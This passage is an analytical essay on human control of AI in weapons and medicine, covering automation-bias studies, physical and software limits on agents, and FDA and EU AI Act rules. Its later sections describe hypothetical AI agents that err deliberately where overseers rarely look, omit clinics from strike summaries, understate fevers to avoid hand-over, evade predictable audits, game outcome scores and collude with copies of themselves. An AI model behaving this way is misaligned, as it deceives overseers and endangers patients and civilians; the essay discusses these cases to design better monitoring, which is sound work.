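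Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If a commander would call off a strike because children were present, the system must be able to detect whether children are present. A good record doesn't show that it can, because the system may have learned a shortcut, like a classifier in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's paper that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

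Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person doesn't have to be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but is responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a commander can be responsible for a munition that nobody can call back.

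Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. For example, a weapon's programmers may know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use.

Suppose a radiologist approves a reading of "no cancer" after the software has scored the exam 2 out of 10. If a visible tumour would have changed her answer whatever the score, the reading tracks what she cares about. If she would have approved any exam with a score of 2, it tracks only the software, including any misleading cue the software relies on. To satisfy the tracing condition, she needs to regard the reading as her own and know which kinds of cancer the software tends to miss, which an overall accuracy figure from the manufacturer wouldn't show.

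An officer who approves a list of forty targets faces a harder version of the same test. If one of the buildings became a clinic last week, it should come off the list, but it will only if the agent's data are recent or the officer checks another source. The officer must also understand how the agent compiled the list. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, the possible presence of civilians, whether staff could deactivate it immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with it. They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because a procedure requires it.

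A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore to blame for the attack.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that current autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition if they could start attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings. Wood thinks this condition is too strict for a machine. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72°F on a day when a visiting colleague has an illness that makes a cold room dangerous. If the room is too cold for the colleague, Wood has used the thermostat carelessly, but he still controls it. In his view, weapons likewise don't have to respond to moral reasons as long as the people who deploy them do.

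The two positions differ less than they appear to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers can satisfy the tracking condition by changing the surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A munition that can't recognise civilians might therefore satisfy the condition if it is used over an empty stretch of sea. Wood's argument also works best for machines with few possible actions. A thermostat's owner can think through everything it might do to a visitor, but a hospital can't do this for an agent that writes its own messages and makes its own plans. Wood excludes systems that keep learning after deployment.

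### Limits set outside the system

Schraagen models his term "bounded autonomy" on the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason sensibly only within a simplified picture of the world. He argues that machines likewise act autonomously only within simplified conditions that people have prepared. He distinguishes platform autonomy, a weapon's ability to select and engage targets, from mission autonomy, which covers what the weapon should do and under what constraints. People, often hundreds of them, hold mission autonomy rather than the weapon.

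Schraagen reports Eggert's objection that programming a weapon doesn't give a person control over it later, when it selects an individual target. Schraagen replies that a weapon that behaved unexpectedly would not have been properly tested, and that any sign of it setting its own goals would be a reason not to use it. This is a good answer for the Harpy, whose engineers can read its programmed condition, but a weaker one for an agent based on a language model, because tests can miss an aim that appears only in unusual circumstances.

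Some limits on a weapon hold even if the tests missed something. Wood points out that a weapon that carries one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Operators can also plan around a known weakness. If an anti-tank weapon can't tell tanks from farm machinery, operators can keep it away from farmland or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out.

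The same approach extends to software agents:

| Limit | What it stops, whatever the system is aiming at | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | A follow-up agent without access to prescriptions can't change a dose | It can still write a misleading note |
| Area | A munition can't strike beyond the range of its fuel | It can still strike the wrong thing within range |
| Duration | An agent can't use its access to records after the access expires | It can still do harm before then |
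| Number of actions | An agent with a cap of 20 bookings a day can't fill a clinic's whole calendar overnight | Any one booking can still be wrong |
| Approval before irreversible steps | A planning agent can't launch a strike that nobody has approved | It can still mislead the person who approves |

A hospital can also use a cap on actions to decide how often to check an agent's work. If an agent can make 20 bookings a day and someone reviews them every week, the agent can make at most 140 wrong bookings between reviews.

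These limits work without the agent's agreement if something outside the agent enforces them. For example, a database can reject changes to prescriptions even if the agent ignores an instruction not to make them. But such barriers can fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face from one another, but they found a way to communicate. A physical limit, such as an empty fuel tank, is much more reliable than a software permission.

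Approval differs from the other limits because a person enforces it. The protection it gives depends on how often that person would notice a bad proposal.

### Whether people catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the detailed results.

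| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment shows that even experts can follow bad advice, but it can't show how often this happens in a clinic. The researchers made up the suggestions, which were wrong far more often than those of software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

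Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software marked aneurysms that weren't there, the share of scans rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

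An error of omission may be even harder to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look again. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who read 60 exams with and without AI. They found a median of 71% of the cancers that the software had missed when they read without it, and 39% when they read with it. The researchers had deliberately included many such errors, so these figures also measure how susceptible readers are to the software's errors rather than how they perform in everyday screening.

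Training doesn't stop doctors from being misled by AI. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model available. Those whose model gave seriously wrong advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the rest. The course may still have reduced the effect, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. People also defer to one another. In a separate experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

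In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report a survey experiment on national security with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew more. The result suggests that a short introduction to AI might make officers overconfident, but doesn't establish it, because the participants were members of the public.

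During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Patriot, a US air defence system, twice misidentified friendly aircraft as missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile heading for the battery, killing both crew members. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Tornado had not answered the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

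The soldiers who shot down the Tornado were in the loop, but almost everything they knew about the approaching object came from the Patriot system that had misclassified it. The US advocacy group ARI points out that the Patriot runs on explicit rules, so engineers could at least trace its failures afterwards. They can't trace failures as reliably in a system that learned its rules from data.

People may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they performed without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4%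 to 22.4%.

This study matters for any plan that relies on people taking over when someone switches a system off. But it did not assign doctors at random, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure "might reduce" detection, as HMP Global Learning Network reported. An editorial on a different colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that study's findings a "reassuring signal".

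### What better supervision could achieve

People also make many mistakes without AI. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of adult outpatients in the United States, or 12 million people a year, experience a diagnostic error. The relevant comparison is between clinicians who use an AI system and clinicians who don't.

In a Swedish breast-screening trial known as MASAI, radiologists did better with AI than without it. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and had 44% less reading to do. The rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds was no worse. So a hospital can benefit from software even if its radiologists overlook many of the software's errors. The trial measured how radiologists and software performed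 together, but not how well the radiologists supervised the software.

Supervisors can also reject good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test this. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns of over-reliance and "algorithmic aversion".

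Dratsch suggested reducing automation bias by showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable, according to the Radiological Society of North America. However, Sánchez finds that explanations generated after a prediction can increase trust without helping people tell good advice from bad.

Getting people to look again may help more. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for revising their assessments after seeing AI output. Some had changed a rating because the software marked something they had overlooked, while others trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the software was the main reason. A hospital could ask radiologists to record their own reading first and to re-examine the image wherever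 the software's output differs. These steps take time, which offsets some of the saving that made the software attractive.

Armed forces can give people less extra time for decisions than medicine can. ARI claims that on-the-loop supervision collapses under realistic conditions, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. It wants US law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. At a thousand targets a day, that adds up to 83 minutes, which armed forces could spare. The delay might stop an operator from pressing a button by reflex, but five seconds is far too short to find out whether a building has become a clinic.

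Some faults show up only when someone reviews many cases together. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program called the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A doctor who sees one false alarm can't tell how often the program is wrong. To find that out, someone has to compare its alerts with what happened to the patients across many cases.

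### Supervising a system that works against its operators

All of these studies concern unintentional mistakes, such as mammogram software missing a tumour. A system whose aims conflicted with its supervisor's could deliberately err where the supervisor was unlikely to look closely, for example by missing a tumour on an exam that a radiologist would probably skim. A supervisor who catches most unintentional mistakes might therefore still catch few deliberate ones.

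The supervisor's sources of information therefore become much more important. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece on AI in warfare, argues that human oversight may be illusory if people rely on the same inputs as the machine. It also warns that a system that controls which options people see can steer their choices without their noticing. Both problems arise when the planning agent writes the only summary the commander reads. An agent whose goal is to get its plan approved will omit clinics, whereas an honest but careless one will sometimes omit a clinic and sometimes a fuel depot, which makes the target look less valuable.

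Supervisors can look for errors that mostly run in one direction. Suppose that, over a year, a hospital finds 20 notes in which the follow-up agent misstated a temperature, and 19 of them made the patient look healthier. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided in that direction would occur by chance about once in 50,000 times. The pattern wouldn't prove that the agent had an aim of its own, because a flaw from training could also produce one-sided errors. But it would give the hospital reason to run the agent again with different incentives and see whether the errors changed.

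Finding misstated notes requires checks that the agent can't predict. If the agent has misstated 20 notes and a nurse compares a random 5% of all notes with the thermometer's own record, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If she always checks on Mondays and the agent has learned this, her chance could fall to zero, because the agent could make sure the notes she reads are accurate. METR has a similar worry that future models might seem to misbehave less because they have learned to avoid detection. Using another copy of the same model to check the notes would also be risky, because OpenAI's agents readily helped one another.

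For strike planning, officers could compare a random sample of the agent's summaries with images and reports that the agent never handled. Checking 20 of a day's thousand targets for half an hour each would take ten hours of work, which a small team could manage. After a few weeks, they might discover that the agent was leaving out clinics, but by then commanders would have approved thousands of strikes based on its summaries.

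## Medical AI and the rule of intended use

In medicine, regulators limit what many systems may do before clinicians begin supervising them. A company that wants to sell a medical device has to state its intended use, meaning what the device is for, and the evidence the company needs depends on that statement. This approach works well for software that reads images but is harder to apply to systems that talk with patients or act on their behalf.

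### What clinicians delegate today

In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, the AI software Transpara mainly determined how many radiologists read each exam. One radiologist read exams scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. About a tenth of exams get each score, so 100 exams needed about 110 readings instead of 200, which explains nearly all of the 44% reduction in reading workload. The software also marked suspicious areas in the highest-scoring exams, but radiologists decided which women to call back.

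In the trial's final results, published in The Lancet in early 2026, the rate of cancers found between screening rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The trial was designed to test only whether the AI group did worse on this measure, not whether it did better.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already allowed more delegation than this in April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for retinal damage caused by diabetes. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in a year, without a clinician interpreting the photographs.

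Abràmoff and colleagues reported the trial behind that decision in npj Digital Medicine in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of an expert reading centre. Among the 819 people they could analyse, the software caught 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The preset targets were 85% and 82.5%. At a practice where 100 of 1,000 diabetic patients have the disease, these rates would mean 87 correct referrals, 13 missed cases and 84 unnecessary referrals. Whether 13 missed cases is acceptable depends on how many of those patients would otherwise have had their eyes examined. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells the software as LumineticsCore, and the FDA has since authorised competitors such as EyeArt.

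A surgical robot called SRT-H has done more complicated work, though not yet on a living patient. Kim and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, described it in Science Robotics in July 2025. One part of the system uses camera images to produce instructions in plain language, for example to grasp a duct or move an arm slightly to the left. Another part turns the instructions into movements. Both learned by imitating recordings of people operating the robot.

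Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. It had to clip the duct and the artery and cut between the clips, which took 17 tasks. It succeeded all eight times and corrected several of its own mistakes in each operation. This is impressive, but eight operations are too few to rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still succeed eight times in a row one time in twenty. The organs also didn't bleed or move with breathing.

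In 2017, Yang and colleagues proposed a scale of autonomy for medical robots, also in Science Robotics:

- Level 0: the surgeon controls every movement.
- Level 1: the robot assists, for example by keeping an instrument out of a forbidden area.
- Level 2: the robot carries out a particular task once a person starts it.
- Level 3: the robot works out how to do the task, and a person selects or approves the plan.
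- Level 4: the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision.
- Level 5: the robot performs a whole operation with no person involved.

SRT-H fits best at level 2, because people chose the operation and the step that the robot would perform. But the robot chose its next movement and decided when to try again without anyone approving its plan, so it had some of the freedom found only at higher levels of the scale. It made no medical decisions. A robot that decided halfway through that the patient needed a different operation would be at level 4.

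In Utah, an AI system does make a medical decision, though a small one. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The pilot excludes painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder that people might abuse. The patient answers questions about her condition and medicines, and the software either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers her to a doctor. Utah could allow this because one of its programmes suspends some state rules for companies that test AI under supervision.

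According to Politico, Doctronic told the state that its AI had agreed with doctors on the treatment plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is weak evidence about renewals, because a patient with a sore throat describes a new problem, while the danger in a renewal may be a kidney test that nobody has repeated for two years. To address this gap, the pilot has doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If they found no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous renewals in that class could still be as high as 1.2%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. That result would be more reassuring for a cholesterol drug than for a blood thinner.

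| System | Who sets the goal | What the system may decide | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpara in MASAI | The screening programme | How many radiologists read an exam | Whether to call the woman back |
| LumineticsCore | The manufacturer, within its authorisation | Whether to refer the patient | Diagnosis and treatment after a referral |
| SRT-H | The surgeon or researcher | The next task and how to move | Whether to operate, and which step the robot does |
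| Doctronic in Utah | The doctor who first prescribed the drug | Whether to renew it now or refer the patient | Whether to start, change or stop the treatment |

In each case, people set the goal before the system starts. The decisions left to the system have grown from how to divide radiologists' time to whether a patient gets her medicine, but none of the four systems may decide what the treatment is for.

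### How intended use confines a device

An intended use is specific. The intended use of LumineticsCore specifies the disease and its severity, the patients (adults with diabetes who have not yet been diagnosed with retinal damage) and the camera. These details determined whom Abràmoff and colleagues had to enrol and what counted as an error. To look for glaucoma in the same photographs, the company would need new evidence and a new authorisation, even if the network could already recognise glaucoma.

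The evidence also applies only to the version that the company tested. Since developers often want to retrain software after it goes on sale, the FDA lets them agree on some changes with it in advance. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes these changes, with its original application. For example, a maker of mammogram software might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of X-ray machine and promise to release the new version only if it still catches at least 90% of the cancers in a fixed test set. The maker could then release that version without another submission, but it couldn't use the plan to extend the software to lung cancer.

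For a fixed-function system, these rules limit both what the company may claim and what the system does. LumineticsCore has no way to prescribe a drug or phone a patient, so it can't go beyond its intended use by itself. It can give wrong answers, and a large enough trial will show how often. But a trial at one set of sites can miss shortcuts like those chest X-ray software has learned, so the choice of sites and cameras matters. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component.

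The rule is much harder to apply to the follow-up agent. Its intended use might be to monitor adults for 30 days after gallbladder surgery, but its language model can also discuss chest pain, a daughter's fever or whether to stop taking an antidepressant, and patients will bring these things up. LumineticsCore is limited by design to two possible results, while the agent is limited largely by an instruction to stay on the subject, which it has to interpret.

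Generative AI devices are also harder to test. In an August 2026 discussion paper quoted by Digital Health Insights, the FDA wrote that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input", and the same input can produce different answers. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that change control plans also suit these devices poorly, because developers can't fully specify the changes in advance. A device company that rents its language model may not even know when the supplier changes it.

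One solution is to put a fixed-function system inside the conversational one. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, as a conversation on the outside with a deterministic protocol on the inside. In such a product, the language model talks to the patient, but written rules determine the medical decision. The model can still mishear or misreport what the patient said, and the protocol will then correctly apply its rules to false information.

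It is unclear whether that clearance makes UpDoc's product the first authorised device with generative AI (AI that produces text or images). A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any such device. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, counts UpDoc's product as a function based on a language model. Both could be right if the FDA regards the dosing rules as the device and the conversation as a way to access them.

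### The FDA's two scales of risk

The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 is its fullest attempt so far to work out how to regulate open-ended systems. The agency's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is not even draft guidance, proposes no change of policy and leaves open whether the law would allow the approaches it discusses. The paper contains 26 questions for the public. The director of the FDA unit that wrote it has since said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That may take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed only years later.

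The paper proposes to judge each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring list four positions on the first scale:

| Position | What the function does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without pointing to an action | A score for the risk of future heart disease |
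| Informational, action-directing | Tells someone what to do | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts while a clinician supervises | Starting a set of clinical orders that a doctor oversees |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts without supervision | Prescribing a drug with no clinician involved |

The second scale can matter more than the first. In the FDA's examples, an AI system that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Innolitics adds that advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash counts as low risk, while advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose counts as high risk, although both only provide information.

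On these scales, Transpara would be informational, and the Utah software would be fully autonomous once doctors stop reviewing its renewals before they are issued. The follow-up agent would fall at several points, because it gives information when it explains how to change a dressing, directs action when it tells the patient to go to hospital, and acts when it books an appointment.

The FDA has noticed that a conversation can move along the first scale. An agent might begin with general facts about fever and end by telling the patient to skip a dose, so the agency would judge the whole course a conversation might realistically take. It would not accept a disclaimer as a defence. Hall Render report that an instruction may still count as one when "talk to your doctor" is added, and that an output can direct action even if it avoids words like "should".

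The second scale also depends on who uses the system, since patients may be less able than clinicians to spot a wrong answer, and general practitioners may be less able than specialists. Measurements such as blood test results can be riskier than they seem because the person who receives the number usually can't check it. For systems that decide when to send a patient for urgent care, the FDA counts both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals as errors. An agent that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an infection, but it would waste staff time and frighten people, so the follow-up agent shouldn't be rewarded for every transfer.

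The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but objects that the FDA gives no consistent way to place a device on them. The Chamber worries that a small change in a device's description could greatly change how it is regulated, so companies would design products around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also argues that a tool isn't riskier just because patients use it, if a clinician sees the result before anyone acts on it. As a lobby, the Chamber has reasons to want lighter rules, but its objection about the lack of a consistent method is fair. Covington likewise finds that the FDA's paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three risk classes the FDA already uses for devices.

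### Examining a device like a doctor

Medical schools test students on a sample of knowledge and skills rather than on every patient they might meet, watch them practise under supervision, and continue to check on them after they qualify. The FDA is considering the same sequence for generative AI under the name "competency assessment".

Manufacturers would begin with benchmarking, running a large set of standard tests without real patients. The FDA would examine the finished product with its instructions, safeguards and interface, because the same language model can behave quite differently in two products. Innolitics lists ten elements from the paper. Three concern safety: recognising an emergency, staying within scope, and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including collecting the right information and calculating doses. Two cover whether the device gives stable answers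 when someone rephrases a question and whether it works equally well for different groups of patients, and the tenth applies only to agents.

Clinical confirmation would come next, and the paper suggests five methods for it, in rising order of rigour. A company could run the device on records of past patients, or run it in a live clinic with its outputs hidden from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment. It could also use trained actors as patients, have clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases, or run a prospective study, though not every device would need one.

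It isn't obvious what score should count as a pass. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing many devices with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The second standard could be much lower than the first. WSGR, a law firm, notes that the paper also raises the possibility of comparing the device with whatever care the patient would otherwise get, including none. By that standard, a follow-up agent that does worse than an attentive nurse might still pass if the patient would otherwise get only a leaflet. The FDA also says that some devices should be tested with the clinician and the AI working together. The results would then include the effects of automation bias, which hospitals would otherwise have to discover themselves.

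A specialist in device regulation objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) that the FDA has started in the wrong place. Manufacturers derive their pass marks from design requirements, and the FDA's paper doesn't explain how to write those for a device whose outputs vary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer that the FDA test named tasks, such as recognising when to call for help. The Chamber's objection has some force. A doctor who passes an exam on heart failure probably also knows not to give the drugs to the wrong patient, but a language model can answer the harder question and fail the easier one. However, testing only the listed tasks can miss what the agent does when a patient raises something that isn't on the list.

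No test before launch can cover everything, so the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty then in return for closer monitoring later. WSGR describes three monitoring methods: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after certain changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and looking for gradual declines in performance. Innolitics strongly supports the trade because a study before launch covers one version at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz is more sceptical because the FDA has said before that later data could fill gaps in the evidence but has been reluctant to rely on it in practice.

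Monitoring by sample works only if the samples are large enough. If the follow-up agent wrongly reassured a patient in one conversation out of 200, clinicians who read 100 random conversations a month would have a 39% chance of seeing at least one case that month. They would need to read about 600 to have a 95% chance. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this reading, and recognises that someone would then have to test those systems too.

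Who does the monitoring also matters. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she was glad of the emphasis on monitoring but that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Large academic hospitals check AI tools themselves, but small clinics may be unable to.

### What falls outside the device rules

The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", according to a paper quoted by Innolitics. Some software that helps clinicians make decisions is not a device under US law. To be excluded, the software must support a professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the professional must also be able to independently review the basis for the recommendation. The FDA revised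 its guidance on such software in January 2026.

According to the National Law Review, the guidance also distinguishes between a single test result, which can count as ordinary medical information, and continuous or repeated measurements, which form a "pattern or signal" typical of a device. The FDA also said it wouldn't enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

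These distinctions would split the follow-up agent's tasks between those the FDA regulates and those it doesn't. Reading a stream of temperatures from a wearable sensor seems to count as a device function, and so does advising a patient directly, since no professional reviews the advice. But Hall Render expects that care coordination, clinical documentation and patient outreach may often fall outside the FDA's authority. The FDA might therefore review how the agent grades symptoms but miss its bookings and some of its notes, even though a misleading note is the easiest way for the agent to keep a nurse from intervening.

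The FDA asks separately about agents that plan several steps, use outside tools and give people fewer chances to review their work. Arnold & Porter report that the agency wants to know whether each of these features calls for extra evaluation or oversight. Covington notes that it proposes no separate rules for agents for now, but its tenth benchmark element gives some idea of what it would look for. In Innolitics' summary, an agent would have to plan within safe limits, detect when a tool has failed and stop for human approval before an irreversible step.

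Some generative AI is already reaching patients under looser terms. The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot lets companies offer certain digital devices without prior authorisation while they collect data on real patients. According to Mondaq's *TEMPO Pilot Enrollment Begins*, the FDA planned to admit about 40 manufacturers in four areas, including diabetes and depression, and they must share their data and later apply for authorisation. The agency can also agree not to enforce some requirements for informed consent. FDA (2026) announced the first participant on 22 July. In September, MedTech Dive reported that the pilot included devices based on generative AI, such as one from Limbic that uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

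TEMPO is linked to ACCESS, a US Medicare payment model that pays for measurable improvements in health rather than for the number of services provided. This could bring specification gaming into a regulated programme. If a company is paid when patients report less depression, it has a reason to tune its voice agent towards better questionnaire scores. An agent could raise the scores by helping patients, or by encouraging them to answer more cheerfully. There is no evidence that any participant has done this. Regulators could check for it by comparing questionnaire scores with outcomes that the agent can't influence through conversation, such as hospital admissions.

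RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and their advice varies widely. Lawyers disagree on whether the FDA could put the paper's approach into effect. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* holds that the approach would almost certainly require changes in the law, while Lenz thinks that the tests before launch fit existing rules and only the later monitoring may need new powers. Luis Gil Abinader, of the nonprofit Generation Patient, wants the government to oversee chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. The discussion paper would not cover chatbots that aren't marketed for health, and a patient can ask one about her wound even if the hospital has limited its own agent.

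### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union regulates medical devices by intended purpose too, and Article 14 of its AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who use them can oversee them effectively. Most AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale count as high-risk.

The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. These oversight measures have to match the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy, so Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Software like LumineticsCore could comply if staff knew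 when to distrust a result and could refer the patient anyway.

None of this binds medical devices yet. The duty was due to apply to them from 2 August 2027. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Devices on sale before the duties begin are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer significantly changes the design.

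The treatment of medical devices may change again before then. In December 2025, as part of a separate reform of the medical device rules, the European Commission proposed moving the devices to the part of the AI Act's list where the high-risk duties don't apply directly. The Commission could then write similar requirements into the device rules. Manufacturers want the move because they would otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws. Patients' protection would depend on whether the new device rules kept the substance of Article 14.

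The requirement for a safe state would rule out a button that froze SRT-H while a clip was half closed on an artery. The duty to make people aware of automation bias is weaker protection, since even doctors trained in AI can follow seriously wrong advice.

### Whether any rule looks for a system's own aims

All of these rules mainly concern errors. The trials of LumineticsCore and Transpara counted missed cases and false alarms, and the FDA's second scale measures the harm from an incorrect output. For fixed-function systems, checking for errors is nearly enough, because an unwanted aim could appear only as a wrong score.

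Several of the FDA's proposed benchmarks would come closer to testing an agent's aims. The emergency element includes resistance to over-reassurance, so an agent that called a fever "slightly warm" could fail. The scope element checks whether hostile prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation can push the device beyond its purpose. Neither element would show why an agent failed. An agent might play down a fever because it misjudged the temperature or because a transfer would hurt its record, and better data would correct only the misjudgment.

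An agent could also pass both a benchmark and a shadow deployment and still have the unwanted aim. If the benchmark didn't penalize transfers, the agent would have no reason to play down a fever. Shadow deployment can also miss the aim because the clinic never sees the agent's outputs, so the agent can't affect whether a nurse takes over, and staff can't observe what it does when she tries.

The methods the FDA lists could be adapted. In a session with trained actors, one could play a feverish patient and another a nurse who says she is about to take over. Testers could run the session twice, once with a transfer lowering the agent's completion rate and once with a transfer counting as a success. If the agent's notes described the same fever as milder in the first version, the testers would have evidence that it was understating the fever to keep the case. After launch, independent clinicians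 could look for the same pattern in random samples of conversations.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to stop the system, but an agent could leave the stop button working and still give a person no reason to press it. The closest European rule on a system's aims applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, not to device makers. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, published in July 2025, includes a commitment for those developers to assess the risk of losing control of their models.

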